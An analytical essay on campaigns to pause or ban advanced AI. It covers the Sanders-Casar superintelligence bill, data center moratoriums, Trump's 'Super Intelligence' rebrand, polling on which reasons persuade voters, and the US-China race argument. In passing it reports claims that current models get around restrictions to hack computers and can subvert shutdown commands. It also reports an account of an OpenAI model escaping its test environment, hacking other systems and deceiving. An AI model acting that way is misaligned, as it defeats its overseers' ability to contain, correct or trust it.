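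The act also covers systems that are not superintelligent under either test. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen points out that the act lists six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors wrote in a September press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another trait on the list. Schlangen concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the act would outlaw what the leading labs make now. The criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

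This criticism of the drafting is hard to rebut. It is less certain that a court would read the bill this way, since "automate" could mean running the whole research process without people, and a press release isn't a legal finding. Schlangen cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. Schlangen grants that people could debate whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating AI research. The headline is also broader than the argument, since "today's AI" includes spam filters, which neither automate AI research nor break into computers, while the argument covers only the most advanced models. But those models run popular chatbots, so the act could take away something people use, even though the word "superintelligence" had seemed to rule that out.

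The sponsors came closest to an answer in September, before the article appeared. They consider some existing systems part of the problem. Casar said in the announcement that AI models had become "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and that Congress should ban such systems immediately. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Sanders telling the Associated Press, "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down.'" On this view, the bill covers models already in use by design. The summary also suggests that a company might not have to scrap such a model, because a new federal agency would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities", such as subverting shutdown commands. This is an argument for a broad ban, but it doesn't explain why the bill's name suggests a narrow one.

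In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which means AI that designs and builds better AI. That would be a narrower target, but it would also need a definition. Schlangen notes that the term appears once in the September bill, without a definition.

The act's title also leaves out the pause, which would halt advanced AI development until the new agency had set rules. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was "OK with" a post in which Sanders asked only for a global pause, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposed the bill because it would permanently ban superintelligence. He also reproduced a post in which Andrew Curran wrote, "All AI development in the United States will be paused." Curran left out the word "advanced", which the sponsors had used to limit the pause. At the time, Curran's post had 309,000 views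 and Sanders's had 111,000.

### Stopping buildings instead of software

The data center moratorium bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez avoids defining intelligence. In the U.S. Senate text, a site counts as an AI data center if companies use it to develop or operate AI models "at scale". It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts of power and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid. An inspector can check the second test by measuring power and examining the cooling system. But a big supercomputer for climate research might meet the second test without training any AI, and the bill doesn't define "at scale" in the first.

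The effect on AI progress would be indirect. Companies could not build new AI data centers or upgrade old ones, but they could keep training models in the ones they had, and they would have a strong reason to get more out of every chip. To keep them from building abroad, the bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers in countries without comparable laws. The bill would not forbid any particular kind of AI, so a company that trained a superintelligence in an existing data center would not violate the moratorium.

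The sponsors nevertheless present the bill as a way to restrain AI. Its findings quote the 2023 letter, the 2025 Statement and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". Its reporting rules, however, deal more with local concerns about data centers. The Secretary of Energy would publish eleven kinds of information about each site every quarter, including its water use, noise, cooling chemicals and wages. None of the eleven covers what models a company trains there or what those models can do.

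The conditions for ending the halt combine both sets of concerns. Congress would have to pass laws that provide for federal review of AI products before release, prevent job losses from AI and share the companies' wealth with the public. The laws would also have to ensure that new data centers don't raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, that nearby communities can reject them, that they get no subsidies and that they create union jobs. Even then, the moratorium would continue until one of those laws expressly ended it. This is a conditional pause with very demanding terms. A person who signs up because of her electricity bill may not know that she is also asking for a halt that lasts until Congress has settled who benefits from automation.

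Local moratoriums on data centers are much more limited. In August 2025, the city council of St. Charles, Missouri, barred new data centers for a year after residents objected to a project near the wells that supply the city's water. The council could do this under its ordinary land-use powers, without taking a position on superintelligence. But a developer turned away by one city can try a neighboring county, so local moratoriums do little to slow AI unless a great many places adopt them.

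Local objections are also easier to meet. A developer may satisfy the neighbors by paying for its own power lines, installing quieter fans and using less water, without making AI any safer. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for refusing data centers fell by 19 points when the alternative included safeguards. Axios notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, have both publicly opposed data centers, but they might not accept the same compromise.

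### The two meanings of "AI moratorium"

The 2023 letter called for a moratorium that governments would impose on AI labs, but by mid-2025 "AI moratorium" usually meant one that Congress would impose on state governments. The budget bill that the House passed that May included a provision to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed the provision, but the name remained in use. Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, describe later attempts to attach an "AI moratorium" to bills that Congress had to pass. A House bill of September 2025 would "establish a temporary moratorium preempting certain State laws", according to its official title in CongressDocket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025).

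"AI moratorium" can be short for either "moratorium on AI development" or "moratorium on state AI laws". The first would slow AI companies down, while the second would remove rules that might slow them down. Someone who wanted strict limits on AI in 2025 had good reason to oppose the second, but readers could easily mistake a headline saying that most voters opposed "the AI moratorium" for evidence that voters opposed a pause.

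Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% of 1,022 voters opposed putting the ten-year provision in the budget bill. Among Republicans, 50% opposed it and 31% supported it. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, published the poll with the research firm Echelon Insights while leading a coalition against the provision. It called the provision a "ban on state AI laws", which makes clear what the provision would stop.

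The same poll shows how much an argument inside a question can affect the answers. While 59% opposed the provision itself, 81% agreed with a statement that AI's advances are "exciting but also bring risks" and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The argument may not explain the whole 22-point gap, because the questions also differed in other ways, such as the first being about this particular budget bill.

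### When all AI became "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Trump signed the White House executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). He told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", and that they "will not acknowledge" the old terms, as quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the new term in the order means everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so it also covers software such as a route planner.

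Federal agencies have adopted the term "super intelligence" unevenly. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, report that the department extended the term to emails, speeches and job titles but kept "artificial intelligence" in legal language. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026), the immigration agency asked companies for "SI-powered" surveillance, but the Pentagon used the old term when it announced a project one day after the order. In December, Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, still found both terms on departments' websites. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

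The order left existing statutes and regulations unchanged, and it doesn't bind Congress. The Sanders-Casar bill has its own definition of "artificial superintelligence", which the renaming doesn't affect. But Trump also told his science adviser to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence by November 28. If Congress adopted one as broad as the order's, federal law would use "Super Intelligence" for all AI, and the drafters of a bill to ban "superintelligence" would need to make clear from the start that they meant something else.

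The order's effect on the slogan "ban superintelligence" can only be inferred. Trump's term differs from the older one in print by a space and two capital letters, but the two sound the same in speech. Anyone who takes the word in the government's sense will hear a proposal to ban every kind of AI, including spam filters. Campaigners chose "superintelligence", the narrowest of the three targets, partly because it excludes such tools, but these listeners will understand it as the broadest.

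Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let s be support for banning AI beyond human ability, a be support for banning all AI, and c be the share of respondents who take the question in the wider sense. A poll would then measure

(1 − c)s + ca

Suppose that s is 60%, a is 20% and a quarter of respondents are confused. The poll would show 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50%, ten points below s, without anyone changing their mind about either policy. These numbers are invented, and the real share of confused respondents might be close to zero, since most people don't read agency websites and many journalists still write "AI". Giella and the other reporters document what officials write and say, which isn't evidence of what voters understand.

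The word may also be turning into a party cue. According to Giella, Trump has called people who keep saying "AI" "the enemy". When a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, whether AI might have caused a nationwide halt to flights, he replied, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember." In *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, Hendrix (2026) took the reply as almost a joke. Some Republicans might start to hear "ban superintelligence" as an attack on something the president has praised. That is a guess too, but a split-ballot survey could test it.

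Trump seems more likely to have chosen the name to make AI sound better in general than to blunt the slogan. In a poll on X, he had also offered "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence", and neither would have interfered with the slogan. Still, the timing fits an attempt to blunt it, and the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) describes the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development".

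### Polls that name superintelligence

Pollsters can avoid most of this confusion by putting a definition in the question. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette did this in a survey of 1,000 registered US voters at the end of September 2026, around the time of the order. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans "at nearly everything", including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. In the survey, 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

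This definition is much closer to the 2025 Statement's than to the act's, so the 58% shouldn't be quoted as support for the Sanders-Casar bill. Voters who object to machines that beat humans at nearly everything might not object to machines that match humans at a broad range of tasks. Voters can also oppose what companies are doing without wanting to send people to prison for it.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults that briefly described two levels of AI and asked about each. For superhuman AI, 64% wanted developers to wait for proof of safety or never build it. For expert-level AI, 57% chose one of these options: 40% wanted developers to wait and 17% wanted them never to build it.

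If the same people answered both questions, the standard error of the seven-point gap depends on how many gave different answers to the two:

SE = √( (b + c − (b − c)²)/n )

Here b is the share who would halt only superhuman AI, c is the share who would halt only expert-level AI, and n is the number of people. If the two answers were unrelated, b would be 0.64 × 0.43 = 0.275 and c would be 0.36 × 0.57 = 0.205. The standard error would then be 1.5 points, and the 95% interval would be about three points either way. The answers were surely related, which narrows the interval, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

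This gap is harder to interpret. Superhuman AI is more powerful, so it may frighten more people. It also seemed further off, since 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. People may find it easier to give up something that won't arrive soon. In either case, they were responding to two different technologies, so the gap doesn't show that the word "superhuman" raises support for a halt. The gap is also fairly small, so most people who would hold back superhuman AI would probably hold back expert-level AI too.

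Most experiments on the words themselves have dealt with simpler systems. In 2022 the psychologist Markus Langer and colleagues published two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, that described the same decision-making software as an "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", a "computer program" and so on. The term affected how complex people thought the software was and how much they trusted it. The name could plausibly affect support for a ban too, but trusting a program that sorts job applications is very different from supporting a law.

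The same test would be harder to run on "AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence", because these are not synonyms. A researcher would have to give every group the same definition, such as AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and change only the label above it. Since September 2026, it would be worth adding a group that reads "Super Intelligence" and asking everyone afterwards whether they thought the ban would cover the chatbot on their phone.

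## Giving extinction, jobs, children or corporate power as the reason

Two campaigners can ask for the same halt to AI systems and give quite different reasons. One says that superintelligence might kill everyone, and the other says that it will put people out of work. A campaigner with room for one line on a leaflet usually has to choose a reason, but the signatories of the 2025 Statement avoided the choice by endorsing a sentence that contains none.

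The reason an advocate gives for a pause may change how many people support it and what they would accept instead. Most research so far has looked at how compelling people find each reason, which is easier to measure.

### The Seismic Foundation's message test

On October 20 and 21, 2025, just before the Statement came out, the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk, and the campaign agency Blue State tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, the field's term for extinction and comparable disasters. The messages were similar in length but used different tactics, such as stating a risk, telling a story or appealing to what other people think.

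The researchers used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random. The researchers wanted to find messages that would make people likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They recruited respondents from five online panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

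Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also scored very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest scores. People picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling more often than the others, and existential risk came last. The three messages about children had the most similar scores, so wording seems to have mattered least for that topic.

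The order varied somewhat by group:

- People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to jobs and children.
- People without children ranked the children theme second.
- Those aged 25 to 34 responded most to inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health than others did.
- Weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.
- Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

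The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", which goes further than these results.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why extinction performed poorly as a reason. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth (and therefore how quickly AI could improve), and engage more with things they can relate to their own lives. All three come from research on other subjects, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI.

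The first explanation, that reminders of death put people off, fits poorly with the result for weapons of mass destruction, because messages about weapons that kill thousands beat messages about inequality. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that worries about global security raised the weapons message's score. Alternatively, people may be able to picture a bomb or an engineered disease but not how AI would end humanity. In that case, the main problem with extinction messages may be that they are vague, which campaigners can address.

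### What a ranking of messages can't measure

A simple way to score a message in this kind of test is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

A score of zero means that people picked the message as best and worst equally often. Since every question produces one "most" and one "least", the scores of all the messages average out to zero if each appears equally often. Some messages must therefore score below zero, even if they would all persuade people. So the low score for existential risk means that people found other messages more compelling, but not necessarily that the extinction messages put them off.

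The study tested only three messages for each theme. This is probably a bigger limitation than chance, since respondents answered 15,945 questions and each message appeared about 3,500 times. One mental health message, a story about an AI therapist ("until it made me doubt what's even real anymore"), did so badly that the theme's average rises to zero without it. Better messages might also have raised the extinction theme's score. However, Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the tactic, so poor writing is less likely to explain the whole result.

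The test also had no control group and didn't ask about a pause, so it can't show how much each message raises support for one. If the jobs messages raised support by four points and the extinction messages by three, most people might still pick the jobs messages as more compelling, which would put extinction last by a wide margin. The ranking could even look the same if the jobs messages didn't raise support for a pause at all, because a person who worries about her job may want retraining instead.

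The jobs theme may not get people to act. Participants in the researchers' focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own employment to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

Many more people express concern about extinction when they rate each worry separately. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries and found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI. Similarly, the AI Policy Institute found that a ban was popular when the alternative was no regulation but unpopular when the alternative was guardrails. Many people probably worry about losing control of AI but rank that worry last when they have to choose.

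The paper also includes data on Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released a statement on extinction risk, but few people searched for "AI regulation" then. Those searches rose noticeably only in August 2025, after news coverage of a 16-year-old's suicide, which reporters linked to a chatbot. The researchers warn that search data are volatile, but the timing suggests that news of the child's death made more people curious about regulation than the extinction statement did. Many of them were probably looking for rules on chatbots, which is a different policy from a pause.

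### Warnings from company leaders and a real incident

Messages about jobs can cite real layoffs, but for a long time messages about losing control of AI could only cite predictions. In 2026 the research firm Engagious tested one script that relied on predictions and another that included a real example. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of tests, on July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. These were small qualitative groups, and Engagious doesn't give their size or say who paid for the tests.

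In the first round, the script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that talk of future dangers no longer seemed like fearmongering.

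Engagious made other changes between the rounds besides the story. It dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done poorly, and argued instead that AI is dehumanizing. The new script also acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction, which may have made some sceptics more receptive. With so many changes and so few participants, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the story. The story is still a plausible explanation, and it fits the idea that extinction messages do badly partly because people can't picture the danger.

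The scripts started with present concerns such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then covered catastrophic risks and finally regulation. Engagious expected that starting with familiar concerns would make the later warnings more credible. That may be right, but Engagious didn't report testing the same script in a different order.

The policies at the end were safety measures:

- government testing of AI systems
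- mandatory reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch"
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws
- more local say over data centers

In the first round, participants supported all six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for measures like these may therefore not need the extinction argument. A pause would mean giving up more, so people might want a stronger reason for it, but Engagious didn't ask about a pause.

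Participants also heard an optimistic script and didn't believe its promises about health, food and the economy. This is only limited evidence that the safety message would remain persuasive against a counterargument, because Engagious itself considered many of the script's arguments weak, and a real opponent would presumably choose better ones.

### Runaway AI and billionaires in a British survey

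Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, published in June 2026, includes a larger dial test and a much-quoted finding about billionaires. The firms Diffusion and CPS Insights conducted the survey, and YouGov collected answers from 2,911 UK adults in November and December 2025. Diffusion names the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, as a partner. In the report, Diffusion advises politicians and campaigners on how to win support for stricter rules, so it has a stake in the result.

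Respondents rated five messages as they listened, using a slider that ran from 0 to 100 and started at a neutral 50. A message about preventing "runaway risks from AI" scored lowest both after ten seconds (53.9) and at the end (66.1). It did better when people rated the messages again after hearing them. This time a message about innovation and growth came last, at 67.1, and one about protecting artists' copyright came first, at 75.4. So the message about losing control was less effective in the moment, but people didn't dislike it. Some focus group participants did reject the idea, however. One called it "scaremongering", and another said that people could simply turn AI off.

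The five messages also proposed different policies. A listener who preferred the copyright message may have liked paying artists more than long-term safeguards, regardless of the reason given. Diffusion concludes that messages work best when they name who is responsible, describe a concrete harm and offer a clear remedy. The test can't establish this because the messages differed in so many ways, though the conclusion seems sensible.

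The finding about billionaires comes from a separate forced choice, in which 63.5% of all respondents preferred to rein in the power of billionaires and 27.1% preferred to support business. Diffusion describes reining in billionaires as the only frame it tested that unites supporters of the left-wing Green Party and the right-wing populist party Reform UK.

| Party respondents would vote for | Chose curbing billionaires | Chose backing business | Gap in points |
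|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 47% | 49% | −2 |
| Reform | 55% | 34% | +21 |
| Labour | 62% | 31% | +31 |
| Green | 90% | 6% | +84 |

Diffusion gives a margin of error of 2.7 points for the full sample. About 23% of respondents intended to vote for Reform, so the margin for that group is at least 2.7 / √0.23 = 5.6 points. The true share of Reform voters who would rein in billionaires could therefore be slightly under half, but their preference for that option over supporting business is too large to be chance.

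The exact wording raises more doubts. Diffusion tested two versions of the statement against billionaires. Both call for reining in "the unchecked power of the billionaires and wealthy corporations" who use technologies like AI. In the first version, they use these technologies to expand their fortunes at the expense of jobs and wages. In the second, they use them to "take over and control too many aspects of our lives and our country", so the takeover is by rich people, not by machines. The alternative was to support the businesses, engineers and scientists behind these technologies, for the sake of the economy and national security.

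Neither option mentions a law, a regulator or a pause. A Reform voter could choose the first because she resents billionaires, even if she has no opinion on AI. To find out whether citing billionaire power persuades people to support regulating AI, Diffusion would have had to describe the same regulation to everyone and vary only the reason.

Diffusion's claim that this was the only frame to bridge the divide also looks too strong. Diffusion sorted the public into six groups by their attitudes to AI and found that one group was moving toward Reform and another toward the Greens. A message calling for an independent regulator with the power to switch off unsafe systems brought all six groups to within 2.7 points of each other. That is at least as good a sign of broad appeal, and the proposal doesn't depend on blaming anyone.

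The two versions of the billionaire statement are a better test of the reasons, because both have the same villain. Support for the two versions differed by no more than four points in four of the six groups. Among the people Diffusion calls Alarmed Populists, 91% chose the version about jobs and wages and 85% chose the one about control. Among Market Optimists, the group most favorable to AI companies, the figures were 31% and 42%. Diffusion writes that the version about control did slightly better among the most populist groups, but its chart shows the opposite for Alarmed Populists. The reason seems to have mattered less than the villain for most people.

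### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that the warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with about 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The experiments presented AI's risks in different ways and then measured people's concerns. Accounts of existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job loss, which remained their greater concern.

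The experiments are better evidence than a message ranking because they measure how a message changed people's concerns. They suggest that a campaigner can talk about extinction without weakening her allies' arguments about jobs. They also support the view that extinction is the harder argument to make, since people still cared more about present harms after reading about catastrophe. But people who worry about catastrophe may not support a pause, so the experiments don't show which reason would win more support for one.

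They also leave part of the critics' argument unanswered. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding concerns individuals and doesn't settle what happens to funding or regulators' attention. Even if voters can worry about both extinction and current harms, a legislative committee has limited time for hearings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes much of the case for distraction, but grants that distraction could happen when people discuss only abstract future systems and explicitly play down current harms, both of which campaigners can avoid.

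FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments with 7,867 US adults in all. Researchers randomly assigned people to read a short message or nothing, then asked about their attitudes, including how much they supported "halting the use and development of AI for existing companies" until an independent ethical assessment was complete and all concerns had been addressed. Comparing the people who read each message with those who read nothing shows how much the message changed support for this conditional pause.

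The messages focused on bias in AI, so they don't allow a comparison of extinction with jobs. Some came close to the argument about corporate power, such as one that accused companies of putting profit above the public interest. The report is from 2026, but the surveys ran from July 2022 to March 2023, mostly before the first open letter made a pause a public issue. The second survey compared 12 messages with the control group, using a 5% threshold for significance. Even if none of the messages worked, on average about 0.6 of them (12 × 0.05) would look effective by chance on any given outcome. A single significant message would therefore be weak evidence unless another survey found the same effect.

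### The argument for leading with extinction

Many people who want a pause want it because they think AI might escape human control and kill everyone. The simplest argument for saying so is that it is their real reason. They may also believe that AI will destroy jobs, and it isn't dishonest to mention a real problem that isn't their main concern. But if a campaigner would still demand a pause even if governments protected everyone's income, then jobs are not her reason for wanting one, and a voter who joined her because of jobs might feel misled.

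There is also a practical argument, because each reason suggests its own remedy, and most of the remedies don't involve a pause.

| Reason for a pause | What might satisfy people instead |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Retraining, income support or a share of AI profits |
| Children | Age limits and rules for chatbots |
| Corporate power | Taxes, competition law or a strong regulator |
| Extinction | Safety measures that people trust to keep AI under control |

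Some polling on jobs fits this. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 79% of the public worry that the government lacks a plan for managing the displacement of entire industries. A good plan could address that worry without slowing AI. According to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, Blue Rose also asked voters to choose between help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for technology companies. Both options assume that AI development continues.

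Concern about children could lead to an even narrower policy. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, 48% of US voters disagreed that chatbots can be good friends and companions for children, and only 8% agreed. A legislator could respond by banning such chatbots for minors without restricting the development of superintelligence. Diffusion warns that if children's safety becomes the only acceptable reason to regulate AI, companies will face little beyond age checks and content filters. In its survey, 38% of parents of children under 18 were worried about AI's threat to children, compared with 41% of other people.

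The danger of such a settlement can be put as a formula. Let s be the share of people who support a pause for a given reason, and let d be the share of those supporters who would switch to another policy that addresses the same reason. The support that remains is

s(1 − d)

Suppose 65% support a pause because of jobs and 52% because of extinction, and a fifth of the people who cite extinction would settle for safety measures. Support based on extinction then falls to 0.52 × 0.80 = 41.6%. Support based on jobs falls below that if more than 36% of the people who cite jobs would settle for job policies, since 0.65 × 0.64 is also 41.6%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the less popular reason could end up with more support. None of the studies above measured d, the share who would settle for something else, for any of the reasons.

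In the AI Policy Institute's poll of June 2026, support for refusing new data centers fell when voters were offered safeguards that included job protections. The safeguards covered several other concerns too, so the poll doesn't show how many people the job protections won over. Most voters also preferred guardrails to a ban on more powerful AI. Advocates who use the extinction argument therefore have reason to be cautious too, because people who fear extinction may settle for less than a pause if they believe the safety measures will work.

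### The argument for leading with nearer harms

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction warnings have had years of publicity without producing a mass movement, and that the public still ranks AI below problems such as war and unemployment. They want campaigners to begin with harms people already recognize. In their view, public anger about chatbots or job losses could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could later use the same rules and institutions against catastrophic risks.

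The evidence for the first step is fairly good. Jobs and children did best in the American test, the message about runaway AI did worst in the British dial test, and Hoes and Gilardi found that people care more about present harms. The second step is much less certain. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could stall at age restrictions or symbolic bans, and that companies could dismiss it as a moral panic. Their list of structural reforms doesn't include a pause. Their results support talking about jobs and children if the goal is audits and testing. A campaigner who wants to stop the development of superintelligence still has to explain why those measures aren't enough, and her argument will probably involve the risk of losing control of AI.

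The strategy can also make campaigners look less than candid. Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they hope to use everyday concerns to build protection against existential risks as well. Opponents can quote this, fairly or not, as proof that the concern for jobs is a pretext. A campaigner who had mentioned extinction from the start would have less to explain. The studies above don't test how voters would react to the accusation.

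She can use both kinds of reason. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that concern about one AI risk rarely comes at the expense of another, and the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi support this for extinction and present harms. The Engagious script combined them by starting with familiar problems, then adding a real incident, and turning to catastrophe last. It would be even more candid to match each reason to its own demand, with job losses as the reason for income support, harm to children as the reason for rules on chatbots, and loss of control as the reason for a pause. The pause would then have to win support on the least popular of these reasons, but its supporters would be less likely to accept a retraining program instead.

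## Answering the race with China

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. The next day, at his golf resort in Ireland, President Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China in AI and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also said winning would help address the risks.

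The race counterframe is the argument that if one country stops, its rival gains. It is the hardest objection for a pause campaign to answer because people can accept it without disputing anything the campaign says about danger. A voter may believe that AI threatens her job and even her life, and still not want her country to be the only one that stops.

The China counterframe can also change what people understand the proposal to be. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) describes the slowdown that company leaders wanted as "coordinated". Trump's objection applies in full if that meant coordination among American companies only, but if it included Chinese companies, he was objecting to something the leaders hadn't proposed.

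### Mutual, verifiable, or not worth winning

People who oppose a pause because of the race with China assume that China won't stop, that it would cheat if it promised to stop, and that the winner will be able to control the AI it has built. Advocates can word a proposal to dispute each assumption.

The first reply is to make the halt mutual, so that it binds one country only if it binds the other. The second is to make it verifiable, so that each country can check on the other. The signatories of the 2023 open letter asked for both, and American campaigners for a nuclear freeze had used similar words in the 1980s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts both into a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its governing council, and each would make its own efforts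 to verify the other's compliance.

The third reply is that winning the race isn't safe, because a country gains nothing from a superintelligence it can't control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the related argument that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

An example with invented numbers shows how the replies depend on one another. Suppose there is a 20% chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, in which case each country loses 100 points. If the builder keeps control, the winner gains 10 points and the loser loses 10. Our country has a 60% chance of winning if it races and no chance if it stops.

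| What the countries do | Expected result for ours |
|---|---|
| Both race | 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10) = −18.4 |
| We stop and the rival continues | 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × (−10) = −28 |
| Both stop | 0 |

Both countries stopping is by far the best of these outcomes, but stopping alone is the worst. More generally, if p is the chance of losing control, w is our chance of winning, G is the winner's gain and L is the loser's loss, racing beats stopping alone by

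(1 − p) × w × (G + L)

This is positive whenever p is below 100%. So a person can believe that superintelligence will probably escape control and still have a reason to keep racing, as long as she thinks the rival will build it anyway. The exception is when racing adds to the danger, for instance because both sides skip safety tests. If a race raised the chance of losing control from 20% to 30%, our expected result from racing would fall to −28.6, slightly worse than stopping alone. Without that extra danger, "winning isn't safe" supports a mutual halt but does little to support a unilateral one.

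Believing that AI is dangerous may also make countries more willing to accept verification. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that countries accepted intrusive inspections under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they believed strongly in the danger of nuclear war. The treaty is an imperfect precedent for AI, because its inspections fall mainly on countries without nuclear weapons, while the countries that would most need inspecting in AI are the two leaders.

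Calling for a "mutual" pause also has drawbacks. A pause that starts only when China agrees may never start, and opponents can say that China will refuse instead of arguing against the pause itself. A mutual limit would also let the country that is behind keep advancing until it reaches the limit. Supporters have to decide whether they would still want a pause if China refused, and most of the short slogans leave this open.

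### What a warning about war changed in 2019

The oldest experiment on these arguments is mostly of historical interest now. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults, with money from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and the philanthropy Good Ventures. One chapter, the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, describes a test of three messages. Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The researchers then randomly chose who would also read a short news article, and which one:

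- The nationalist article said that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- The article on the risk of war said that the race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The article on common humanity gave the same warning about war, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

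Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

Only the article with Musk's warning had a clear effect. It lowered agreement with military investment by 27%, which is probably a drop in the average rating rather than the share of people who changed sides. The nationalist article and the one on common humanity changed little, and none of the three did much to raise support for cooperation with China. A pause campaign would need people to support a deal as well as be less keen to race, and fear of war only helped with the racing.

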